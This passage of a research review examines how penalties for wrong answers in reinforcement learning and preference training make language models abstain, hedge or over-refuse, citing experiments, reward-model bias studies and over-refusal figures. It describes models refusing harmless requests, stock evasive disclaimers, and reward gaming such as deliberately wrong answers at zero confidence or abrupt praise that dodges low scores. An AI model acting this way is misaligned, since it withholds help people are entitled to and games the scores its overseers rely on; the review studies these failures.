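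The forces also vanished as predicted. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero on a fixed batch of questions, and the gradient from the anchor's effect on the gate was below 0.0000000002. In a control run at the same step, the reward gradient was 108.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered, but late. This model was more cautious from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to abstain. By step 10 it had almost stopped answering, and it didn't start again until somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943. Its median probability of answering then rose to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many answerable questions still mostly went unanswered. Its control run had reached 93% within ten steps. The logic-puzzle runs lasted only 312 steps, so a developer could easily stop before a recovery like this.

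These results show that the collapse can happen in a real language model. They don't show how often it happens in commercial training, because the team chose the mixture to produce the collapse and both models come from one family. They also don't show what happens when a model can refuse in its own words at any point in an answer.

### When any λ turns into 1

Che and colleagues ran those tests with a method that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. The division is what makes training behave as if λ were 1 once answers are rare. Suppose the model responds to a prompt G times, abstains in all but one, and earns r for the remaining answer. The average reward is r/G and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's advantage is

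$$\frac{r-r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\operatorname{sign}(r)\sqrt{G-1}$$

The size of r cancels and only its sign survives.

When answers are common, the penalty keeps its intended size relative to the reward for a right answer. In a group of eight with two right answers, two wrong ones and four abstentions, at λ = 4.5, a right answer's advantage is 0.47 above that of abstaining and a wrong answer's is 2.11 below it. The second gap is 4.5 times the first, which matches λ.

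If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, for example, training at λ = 4.5 pushes it to abstain when it answers often and to answer when it rarely does. It settles at the answering rate where the two pushes balance, which depends on the group size (the number of samples per prompt). Quadrupling the group size cuts that rate to roughly a quarter. Che and colleagues checked this by training only a small gate on top of a frozen model. When they raised the group size from 64 to 256, the crossover point moved by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. Below that point, changing λ made no difference to how fast the gate moved. A model's caution can therefore depend on a sampling setting that its developers chose for other reasons.

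### Milder penalties mostly work

*TruthRL*, a paper from Meta and two American universities, used λ = 1 and found no collapse. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with retrieved documents. Before training, the model was right 48.8% of the time and wrong 43.5% of the time. Afterwards it was right 56.6% of the time, wrong 19.4% and abstained 24%. On questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time. A version trained without any credit for abstaining was right 60.3% of the time, so the mild penalty reduced right answers somewhat.

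They also changed the reward for abstaining to −0.5 and to +0.5, which is the same as setting λ to 0.33 and 3. At λ = 0.33, the model was right 57.7% of the time and abstained on 15.4% of questions. At λ = 3, it was right 50.5% of the time and abstained on 33.7%. As in the mathematics runs, the first increase in the penalty reduced the number of correct answers only a little, and the later one reduced it more.

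The caution in *TruthRL* mostly didn't spread to other subjects. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, the model abstained only 2.7% of the time and was right slightly more often than before. A comparison model abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems. It was trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with "I don't know" as the example answer to questions beyond its knowledge, and never received a penalty. Widespread abstention is therefore not by itself a sign of harsh scoring, because a model can also learn it by imitating cautious answers.

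In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on medical exam questions and got very different results from two small models. With no points for abstaining (λ = 1), Qwen3-4B abstained 16% of the time and IBM's Granite 2B 78%. At a reward of 0.3 (λ = 1.86), Qwen abstained 41% of the time and Granite 100%. They tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the models is far too large to be noise.

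Why would one model collapse at a penalty that the other handles well? Che and colleagues' condition about losing points on average suggests an answer. If a model answers everything, it breaks even when λ equals its share of right answers divided by its share of wrong ones. Granite was right on 46.8% of these questions before training, so its break-even penalty was 0.88, just under the λ of 1 at which it went mostly silent. Qwen was right on 67.5%, so its break-even penalty was 2.1, which no run exceeded. The same calculation for the other experiments, using the version of each model trained without a penalty, gives a rough pattern:

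| Model and task | Break-even λ | Abstention at each λ |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, medicine (Jha and colleagues) | 0.9 | 0% at 0.33, 7% at 0.6, 78% at 1, 100% at 1.86 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 1.0 | 46% at 1, 79% at 2, 93% at 5, 99.6% at 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts with documents (*TruthRL*) | 1.5 | 15% at 0.33, 24% at 1, 34% at 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine (Jha and colleagues) | 2.1 | 0% at 0.33, 6.5% at 0.6, 16% at 1, 41% at 1.86 |
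| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 5.3 | 20% at 1, about a third at 10, 100% at 20 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 7.7 | 6% at 1, 8% at 2, 13% at 5, 34% at 10 |

No model with a penalty below its break-even point abstained on more than about two fifths of the questions. Every near-total collapse happened above that point, but passing it doesn't guarantee a collapse. The *TruthRL* model at λ = 3 was at twice its break-even penalty and still answered two thirds of the questions. The medical model at λ = 2 answered about a fifth and was right on 75.5% of those, above the 67% required under the scoring rule. It had become very selective, as a model that is usually unsure must be to score well under that rule.

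One reason may be that these models wrote out their reasoning before deciding whether to answer, which gave them more information for the decision. Che and colleagues' gate decides at the first word-piece, before the model has tried the problem.

Che and colleagues see no conflict between their theory and the successes of *TruthRL* and of Pan and colleagues, who started from the same reward and adjusted the credit for abstaining to each question's difficulty. Both studies used λ = 1 in their main runs, so replacing λ by 1 changes nothing there. Both probably also trained on questions where answering everything gains points on average, which is plausible for *TruthRL* because its model was already right more often than wrong.

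A λ of 1 is not safe for every model, though. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that takes off a point for each wrong answer. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. According to Che and colleagues, training those models on such questions at λ = 1 would initially push most of them towards refusing if their refusals follow a sharp confidence threshold.

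The size of the penalty is a poor predictor of caution unless one also knows how the model behaved beforehand. On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never answered "I don't know", and reinforcement learning at λ = 0.6 left it at zero abstentions, because training can't reward a response that never appears. Jha and colleagues then used SFT to teach it to abstain on questions it had got wrong. After that, increasing λ from 0.03 to 1 raised abstention from 5% to 96%. On the medical questions, the same kind of preparation had the opposite effect, and abstention stayed between 4% and 8% at every penalty they tried, from 0.33 to 1.22.

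### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

In Che and colleagues' remedy, the model always answers and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Training scores the report with the Brier score, $1-(Y-c)^2$, where Y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model gets the highest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. After training, the developer chooses a penalty λ for wrong answers and withholds every answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). Because the model doesn't learn to abstain during training, hard questions can't teach it to abstain on easy ones. The developer can also change the penalty later without retraining the model.

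The Brier score alone would create a new problem, because a model could gain points by deliberately answering hard questions wrong and reporting zero confidence. A model that reports its confidence honestly scores an average of $1-q(1-q)$, where $q$ is its chance of being right. That is 0.79 for a question it gets right 30% of the time, and 1 for a question it always gets wrong. Che and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for correct answers, which must be worth more than 1 point. They used 2.

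They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mixture that had made it stop answering. At the λ = 4.5 cutoff, the share of questions it answered rose from 47% to around 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. In both cases, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state. The method is untested when the model has to put its confidence into words.

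The remedy may also do worse than direct training when direct training doesn't collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their own models on MATH with one that stated its confidence, trained with another group's similar method. At λ = 1 the models performed nearly equally. At λ = 10 the model that stated its confidence abstained on 55% of the problems and got 43% right, while the model trained directly at that penalty abstained on 34% and got 63% right. Both made about the same number of errors. The confidence reports were informative, but many right answers fell just short of the 91% cutoff, so a strict threshold can make a model overcautious after training as well as during it.

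### The missing experiment in preference training

A brief search found no experiment that varies the size of a penalty in preference training and then measures hedging or output diversity, though a few studies come close.

Pan and colleagues used DPO to train a comparison model on pairs in which "I don't know" was the chosen answer and a wrong answer was the rejected one. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with at least 87% for the other methods, because it abstained too much. So preference training can make a model overcautious when the pairs favour abstaining. But they didn't try a harsher or milder version, and the questions were factual.

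In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) changed how much the rejected answers count. They argue that these answers dominate DPO's loss, so training may fail to make the chosen answers more likely. Their variant limits the influence of the rejected answers, which in effect makes the penalty milder, and they report that it trains better than existing methods. Testing for blandness would also require counting the hedges in the resulting answers or sampling the same prompt many times.

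The nearest test of diversity is *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). Its risk-averse version of RLHF focuses on the lowest rewards instead of the average, so a terrible answer matters far more than an excellent one. When GPT-2 wrote continuations of film reviews, the risk-averse version was among the most diverse, judged by the share of distinct words, word pairs and word triples. This is mild evidence against the idea that stressing bad outcomes makes text more uniform, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, the rewards concerned sentiment and toxicity, and varied wording doesn't rule out hedging.

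A newer method could make a proper test fairly easy to run. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose risk aversion users can set when they run it, whereas the earlier risk-averse method needs a separate model for each level. Researchers could give such a model the same requests for essays and advice at several settings, and measure how often it hedges and how much its answers vary.

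## Does ordinary human feedback reward hedging or punish it?

In ordinary preference training, the penalty for a mistake is however much raters mark it down. That penalty would teach hedging only if raters noticed mistakes and disliked them much more than cautious answers. Most of the direct evidence points the other way, at least for factual questions. Much of it comes from human ratings, reward models and the chatbots trained with them, so it reflects actual preference training more directly than the experiments with explicit penalties do.

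### What raters mark down

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A second group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating by an estimated 0.95 points, bad formatting by 0.76, and a factual error by only 0.35.

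If a refusal is the safe option, these costs imply a penalty weight of

$$\lambda=\frac{0.35-0.95}{0.95}\approx-0.63$$

A negative λ means that a wrong answer scores better than declining, so a model should answer no matter how unsure it is. The figure is rough because these tasks seldom called for an "I don't know", and raters may forgive an honest "I don't know" more readily than a flat refusal. But it is far below the λ of 5 or 10 at which models in the penalty experiments gave up many right answers.

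Crowdworkers probably penalise factual errors so little because the errors are hard to spot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Refusals are obvious, but checking a fact takes work. A reward model trained on such judgements will therefore learn to penalise refusals heavily and factual errors only lightly.

A confident tone makes errors even harder to spot. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers underestimated the factual error rate by about 5 percentage points for cautious texts, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for assertive ones. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than the ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet the crowdworkers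 thought they contained more. Overall ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

Training on such ratings may make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar ratings. This result is preliminary, as they say, because the models differed in many other ways, and the main comparison model, Cohere's Command, had also been trained on preference scores, though by a different method.

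*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison between successive versions of GPT-3. The team gave the models multiple-choice questions and often asked them to say how certain they were. The pretrained and SFT versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the RLHF version did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its pretrained and chat versions, though that comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF. In the main test, run in 2023 on nine models, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

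They then looked for the cause in four public sets of preference data. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts expressing doubt won 9% less often than plain ones. Texts expressing emphatic certainty also did slightly worse than plain ones, so the raters were penalizing doubt a little rather than rewarding emphatic certainty.

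### Reward models enlarge the bias

The bias is much larger in a reward model trained on those same datasets. Zhou and colleagues had it score different openings to an answer about a country's capital. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and doubtful ones averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful openings means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. That greatly exaggerates a 9% difference, although the test used bare openings and a single small reward model that is weak by current standards.

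*One Bias After Another* updates this with five reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. All five models scored wrong answers lower with the hedge than without it, whereas an ideal reward model would score them higher because the hedge at least warns the reader. The models also tended to score right answers lower with the hedge, which accounts for the 22.6% drop in accuracy.

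Together, these two results imply that there is no confidence level below which hedging scores better. If the unhedged version of an answer scores higher both when it is right and when it is wrong, then it scores higher on average for every value of $q$. A language model trained on such scores should drop the "I'm not sure" even when it is almost certainly wrong.

The researchers removed much of this bias against doubt by finding a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracting it. Afterwards, the models favoured direct answers on questions where they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers on questions where they couldn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the bias seems separable from the ability to judge quality. However, the researchers didn't train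 a language model with the corrected scores, and all the questions had checkable answers.

People who compare chatbots for their own purposes may show the same bias. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public asks questions and picks the better of two answers. The paper warns that longer and more confident answers may beat cautious ones of similar quality, but it doesn't measure the effect.

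When raters mark down doubt, they discourage accurate hedges, which help people decide when to trust an AI. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game in which they could either trust an AI's answer or look it up. When the AI hedged only on its wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. When five early answers were confidently wrong, participants did worse even in later rounds, where the hedges were accurate again. In another part of the study, participants trusted plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as emphatic ones, so a model that has stopped hedging sounds sure of everything even without emphatic language.

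### What models do when errors cost points

When Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models in the prompt that errors would be penalized, the models almost never abstained. This is evidence against the idea that human feedback has made models cautious in general, because a cautious model should abstain more when errors are heavily penalized. Models built for long reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were among the least responsive to the stated penalty, and some models became less accurate when it was higher.

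This doesn't show that human feedback caused the guessing, because the models had also gone through RLVR, whose usual scoring favours guessing too. Mohamadi and colleagues blame both kinds of training, but their test can't separate their effects.

Some newer models guess far less. In 2025, nearly every leading model scored below zero on a factual test from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The latest version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), still uses λ = 1 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

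The published figures can also be used to estimate how often two of these models guess. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Wrong answers therefore make up roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon that share is 11%, which works out at about 59% right, 5% wrong and the rest declined or partly answered. Gemini scores higher at λ = 1 because it guesses less, but Fable would score higher if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point.

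So current training methods can produce either habit, and we can't tell from the scores which part of the training produced it. Not every new model has become more cautious, either. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the score of Fable 5, an earlier version, to high accuracy rather than a low rate of false answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 had. These results don't look like the effect of a penalty that has made every model timid.

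### Where hedging does seem to pay

Yet users and developers have complained about hedging for years. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra cite another 2023 talk by Schulman for a list of ChatGPT's faults that includes wordiness, self-doubt, refusals, repeated phrases and hedging. They regard these as signs of over-optimisation. On their account, the reward model gives too high a score to phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, and reinforcement learning then produces more of them.

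Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that an over-optimised language model does get better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but that the reward was never quite the right target. The model's usefulness rises at first, then falls while the reward keeps climbing. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model does well only on examples it has already seen.

A very small error in the reward is enough to make a stock caveat common. Suppose raters favour answers with the caveat 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If 5% of answers contained it before training, then at β = 0.05 the exact solution under the KL anchor puts it in 74% of answers, even though nobody has penalized a mistake. If raters disfavoured the caveat by the same margin, its share would drop to about 0.1%. Over-optimisation explains how a slight preference can become a constant habit, but not why the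 preference would favour hedging. Lambert gives wordy, confident-sounding answers as an example of over-optimisation, and says it is still unclear which errors in training cause the various symptoms.

Vagueness is the only form of evasion with direct evidence of a reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used GPT-4o to rewrite answers as broad overviews, then to rewrite those overviews as concrete answers of about the same length. Most of the 100 questions were about research on language processing. Four reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with the majority of three human experts, all members of the research team, on more than half the questions. The paper suggests that vague statements may be harder to prove false and therefore be penalized less in the training data, which closely matches the penalty hypothesis.

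The team didn't test that explanation, and there are others. The vague versions were written under instructions to give an overview that sounded comprehensive, so the reward models may have been responding to breadth. The vague answer in the paper's example is also divided into headed topics, and reward models strongly favour structured text. After the team added 1,000 training pairs in which a vague answer lost, the reward models favoured vague answers about 30 percentage points less often. The preference therefore depends heavily on which comparisons a reward model was trained on.

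This kind of vagueness also doesn't express doubt. One of the paper's examples, that exercise supports health and enhances well-being, is entirely confident but contains very little information. A reward model can score it above a specific answer and still mark down "I'm not sure" without contradiction.

The study by Hosking and colleagues happens to include an example of confidence and caution in the same model. They asked for a recipe for sloe gin, a liqueur made from gin and a sour fruit. Command gave one. Llama 2, which sounded unusually assertive in the ratings, warned that making sloe gin at home could be tricky, might be illegal in some places and could involve harmful ingredients. It never expressed any doubt about whether it knew the recipe. (The warning may well come from training against harmful answers, which is a separate possible source of caution.)

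Horn (2026) complains of something similar in newer models. In a short post from November 20, *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, he says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly add a caveat or a small disagreement, even when the right answer is simply yes or no. His example is Opus 5.5 calling a claim literally wrong but a weaker version of it plausible. He suggests that this may be a way to avoid sycophancy, an imitation of how knowledgeable people talk, or something that reinforcement learning happened to reward.

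This is one user's impression, without any counts. *Sophistication disinhibition relationship in language models* reports the opposite trend, that more recent models are less formal and hedge less, but three language models supplied the ratings and the author noticed the pattern by looking at charts. A brief search found no statement from 2026 in which a developer describes reducing caveats, so Horn's guesses can't be checked against the companies' own accounts.

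### How the same scoring can produce both

Language models guess confidently on factual questions with short answers, while their constant caveats appear mostly when users ask for advice or about disputed claims. The two behaviors are compatible because they occur on mostly different kinds of questions. One way to connect them is to let $q$ stand for the chance that a rater accepts an answer, instead of the chance that it is right.

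Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right about an obscure fact, and raters miss half of its errors, so they accept 70% of its answers. At λ = 1, answering earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whereas with perfect checking it would earn 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The raters' feedback therefore rewards guessing, even though the model is wrong more often than right.

Now suppose people disagree on a question, and 55% of raters share the view the model would express. Stating that view earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, while a qualified answer that nobody much minds might earn 0.3. The penalty is the same as before, but 45% of raters will disagree with the stated view however confident the model is.

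On the contested question, the size of the penalty also matters, since with these numbers the qualified answer wins only if λ is above 0.56. The penalty hypothesis is therefore more plausible for opinions and advice than for facts, where raters often don't notice mistakes. If a grader reliably catches factual errors, training can start to reward hedging there too. For this reason, *ClaimDiff-RL*, which uses an automated judge to check image descriptions claim by claim, discounts the reward for excessive hedging.

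The evidence for the factual half of this account is fairly good. Human ratings, preference data and reward models all show a bias against expressed doubt, and the 2024 finding about reward models held up in better models in 2026. The comparison of GPT-3 versions suggests that the bias carries over to the trained model. A more convincing test would be to train one language model with a biased reward model and a copy of it with a corrected reward model, then count how often each guesses.

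The evidence on advice and contested topics is much thinner. Stock qualifications could come directly from a written instruction to reward humility, such as the one OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers, from a reward model that overvalues warnings or breadth, or from an effort to make a model less agreeable. None of the studies here measured whether raters prefer advice with a stock caveat to the same advice without one. Researchers could test this with a small change to the method in *One Bias After Another*, by adding "it depends on your circumstances" to an answer and checking whether the score goes up.

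## Do penalties for harmful answers spill over into general caution?

When Hosking and colleagues let crowdworkers rate texts by whatever criteria they liked, refusing lowered a text's rating by almost one point out of five. In safety training, raters often judge only which of two answers is less harmful. Refusals do very well by that criterion because an answer with no content is unlikely to hurt anyone.

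Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A full answer earns 2 points for helpfulness. For harmlessness, it earns 1 point if raters consider it safe and loses c points if they consider it harmful. A refusal earns 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. If p is the chance that raters consider the full answer harmful, answering scores better on average only if

$$2+(1-p)-pc>1,\quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{2}{1+c}$$

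At c = 3 the model should answer as long as p is below 50%, and at c = 19 only if p is below 10%. These cutoffs match penalty weights of λ = 1 and λ = 9. But if raters judge only harmlessness on this prompt, the 2 points for helpfulness disappear and a full answer can never score better than a refusal, so λ is effectively infinite, however small c is.

### How Anthropic's early assistants became evasive

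Anthropic, the company behind Claude, encountered this spillover in 2022. It collected two sets of human comparisons for preference training. For one, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more *harmful* answer.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many early versions of the model gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to training that pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model could probably score very well on the provocative prompts just by recognising them and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful.

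The wording of the task made this worse, because choosing the more harmful answer shows a model what to avoid but not which of many harmless answers is best. Anthropic wanted the assistant to explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the idea, but the data gave little guidance on how to do that. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without reducing the penalty for harm.

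Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed evasiveness more directly to the ratings, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Once a conversation had touched on something objectionable, the assistant could stay evasive until the end. For new comparison tests, the team told crowdworkers to prefer the more open and thoughtful of two equally harmless answers. The older assistant's harmlessness ratings then fell over the later stages of its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. They had also switched crowdworker suppliers, so the instructions may not explain all of the change.

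### From harmful requests to harmless ones

Over-refusal occurs when a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that contain the same words or touch on the same subjects. The reward model may be one cause. The first Anthropic paper suggests that a reward model trained on both sets of comparisons may first classify a conversation by which set it resembles and then score the answers accordingly. If so, it could favor refusing a harmless question about poisons, as it would for a provocative prompt.

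The answer preferred for helpfulness tends to be the one judged more harmful. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness judgments, and vice versa.

Larger reward models handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. The team increased the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the training loss from 1 to 10. This weight sets how much each comparison counts and is different from λ. Accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. A capable reward model can therefore be trained with much more weight on harmlessness and still identify helpful answers. This evidence comes from preference training itself, but it concerns the reward model's accuracy, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with it.

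XSTest, from 2023, was one of the first systematic tests of over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus 200 harmful prompts, since a model that never refuses anything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused more than a third of the harmless prompts outright.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Recent models seem to refuse far less. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often five models refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It also reports how often each model handled harmful requests without helping to cause harm. Anthropic tested the models alone and, where possible, with the standing instructions that its Claude.ai website adds to every conversation.

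| Model | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmless requests refused, on website | Harmful requests handled safely, on website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 94.7% | 0.34% | 99.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 96.3% | 0.47% | 98.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 96.7% | 1.54% | 99.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 96.9% | 0.59% | 99.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | 97.1% | not available | not available |

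Safety training doesn't have to produce widespread refusals. Fable 5 refused fewer harmless requests than Sonnet 5 and handled slightly more of the harmful ones safely. Adding the website's written instructions, with no change to the training, increased both safe handling and over-refusal in every model tested. For Fable 5.1, safe handling rose by almost five percentage points and over-refusal by a third of a point.

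These numbers have several limitations. Anthropic wrote the test, and the harmless requests in it are clearly harmless. The test also counts only cases where the model declined to engage, so an answer full of warnings still passes. The rates aren't directly comparable with those from XSTest, which uses different prompts.

The grading of the harmful requests also shows how easily a strict standard can favour evasion. In one flagged answer, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic says that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use, and that it grades conservatively to see more potential failures. Conservative grading makes sense for a test, but as a training reward it would score a flat refusal above advice meant to reduce harm.

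The trade-off persists in some areas. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June, it reported that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests of the company's coding agent, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Many refusals that users see come from classifiers, separate programs that run alongside Fable models and block certain conversations, rather than from the trained model. Anthropic left these classifiers out of the tests in the table. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index to an older model, Opus 4.8. It adds that another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says that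 in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% but kept those on areas such as virology and toxicology.

The classifiers make the same trade-off as a harsh penalty. Anthropic treats a missed attack as much worse than a blocked harmless request, so it accepts some false alarms. But the classifiers are separate from the model, so refusals that users see when they ask Fable 5 biology questions are poor evidence of how preference training affected it.

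### Does a steeper penalty cost helpfulness?

A more direct test is to make bad outcomes count for more during training and see whether the model becomes less helpful. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, did this with Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained two reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Developers often just add such scores together, which lets a very helpful answer make up for being dangerous. The team instead transformed the harmlessness score r before adding it:

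$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+r) & \text{if } r>0\\ b\,r & \text{if } r\le 0\end{cases}$$

With the penalty factor b set to 2, a harmlessness score of −3 counts as −6, while a score of +3 counts as only 1.4. This way of weighting scores comes from economics, where it describes someone who values the first loaf of bread far more than the hundredth.

Harsh penalties did not make this model more evasive than one trained on the plain sum. A larger language model compared the two and rated 55% of the harmlessness comparisons as ties. The harshly penalized model won 75% of the rest, and it won 52% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties.

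The model trained on the plain sum was the evasive one. When a user asked for hot dog toppings, it named none, wished the user a great day and added that it was not a doctor. It attached similar medical disclaimers to answers about surge protectors and food culture. The researchers think this inflated the harmlessness score on questions where there was hardly any harm to avoid.

The team also varied the two parts of the transformation separately. In this table, 0.5 means the judge rated a model equal to the one trained on the plain sum.

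| Positive harmlessness scores | Penalty factor b | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full | 1 (plain sum) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counted in full | 2 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Counted in full | 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Flattened by the logarithm | 1 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Flattened by the logarithm | 2 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Flattened by the logarithm | 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Doubling the penalty for harmful answers raised helpfulness in both halves of the table, though it's unclear why. The most evasive model had flattened gains and no extra penalty, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed from its answers that it was dodging questions.

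Noise may be part of the explanation. In another version of the experiment, any harmlessness score below 5 counted as a loss. With flattened gains, helpfulness was then 0.57 at b = 1, 0.17 at b = 2 and 0.57 at b = 3. Swings that large between neighbouring settings suggest that a single training run isn't very reliable. So the study is weak evidence that steep penalties improve helpfulness, but fairly good evidence that a model can be trained with a steep penalty and stay about as helpful as before. The study used real preference data, but it tested only one small model and didn't measure output diversity.

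The risk-averse version of RLHF, whose varied vocabulary came up earlier, goes further and eventually ignores good outcomes altogether. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst share α of answers:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R\le q_\alpha\big]$$

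Here $q_\alpha$ is the reward that a share α of answers score at or below. At α = 0.2, the model learns only from the worst fifth of its answers. Training starts with all the answers and gradually drops the best ones, because the model also needs some successful answers to learn from early on.

The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue toxic comments without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −2.47 after SFT, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. Scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 across the three training runs, so the gap between the two RLHF versions is uncertain. The improvements on the two toxicity tasks were smaller, from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83, but much more consistent between runs.

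The measured side effects were small. On the reviews, the share of distinct words fell from 0.887 to 0.874, and the shares of distinct word pairs and triples hardly changed. Perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a fixed set of real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Making the training more risk-averse, by using the worst 20% of answers instead of the worst 40%, raised the reward a little further and perplexity by another 2.3. The risk-averse model's answers were no shorter.

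However, these measures miss abrupt switches to praise that don't fit the prompt. One prompt called the film awful and the plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting", and the risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment scorer gave this a good score. Sudden praise avoids a low score whatever the prompt was, much as a refusal does in a chatbot. Counting distinct words within each text can't reveal whether a model praises every film in the same way. The training also didn't score helpfulness, so the experiment only loosely resembles training a chatbot on human preferences.

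### Making a good answer worth more than a refusal

Ordinary RLHF on human preference data about safety can produce a model that refuses almost everything. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B this way, and its usefulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23 as it came to rely on phrases like "sorry but I cannot assist with that". They argue that a single number per answer is too coarse because it doesn't show the model which part of the answer was at fault.

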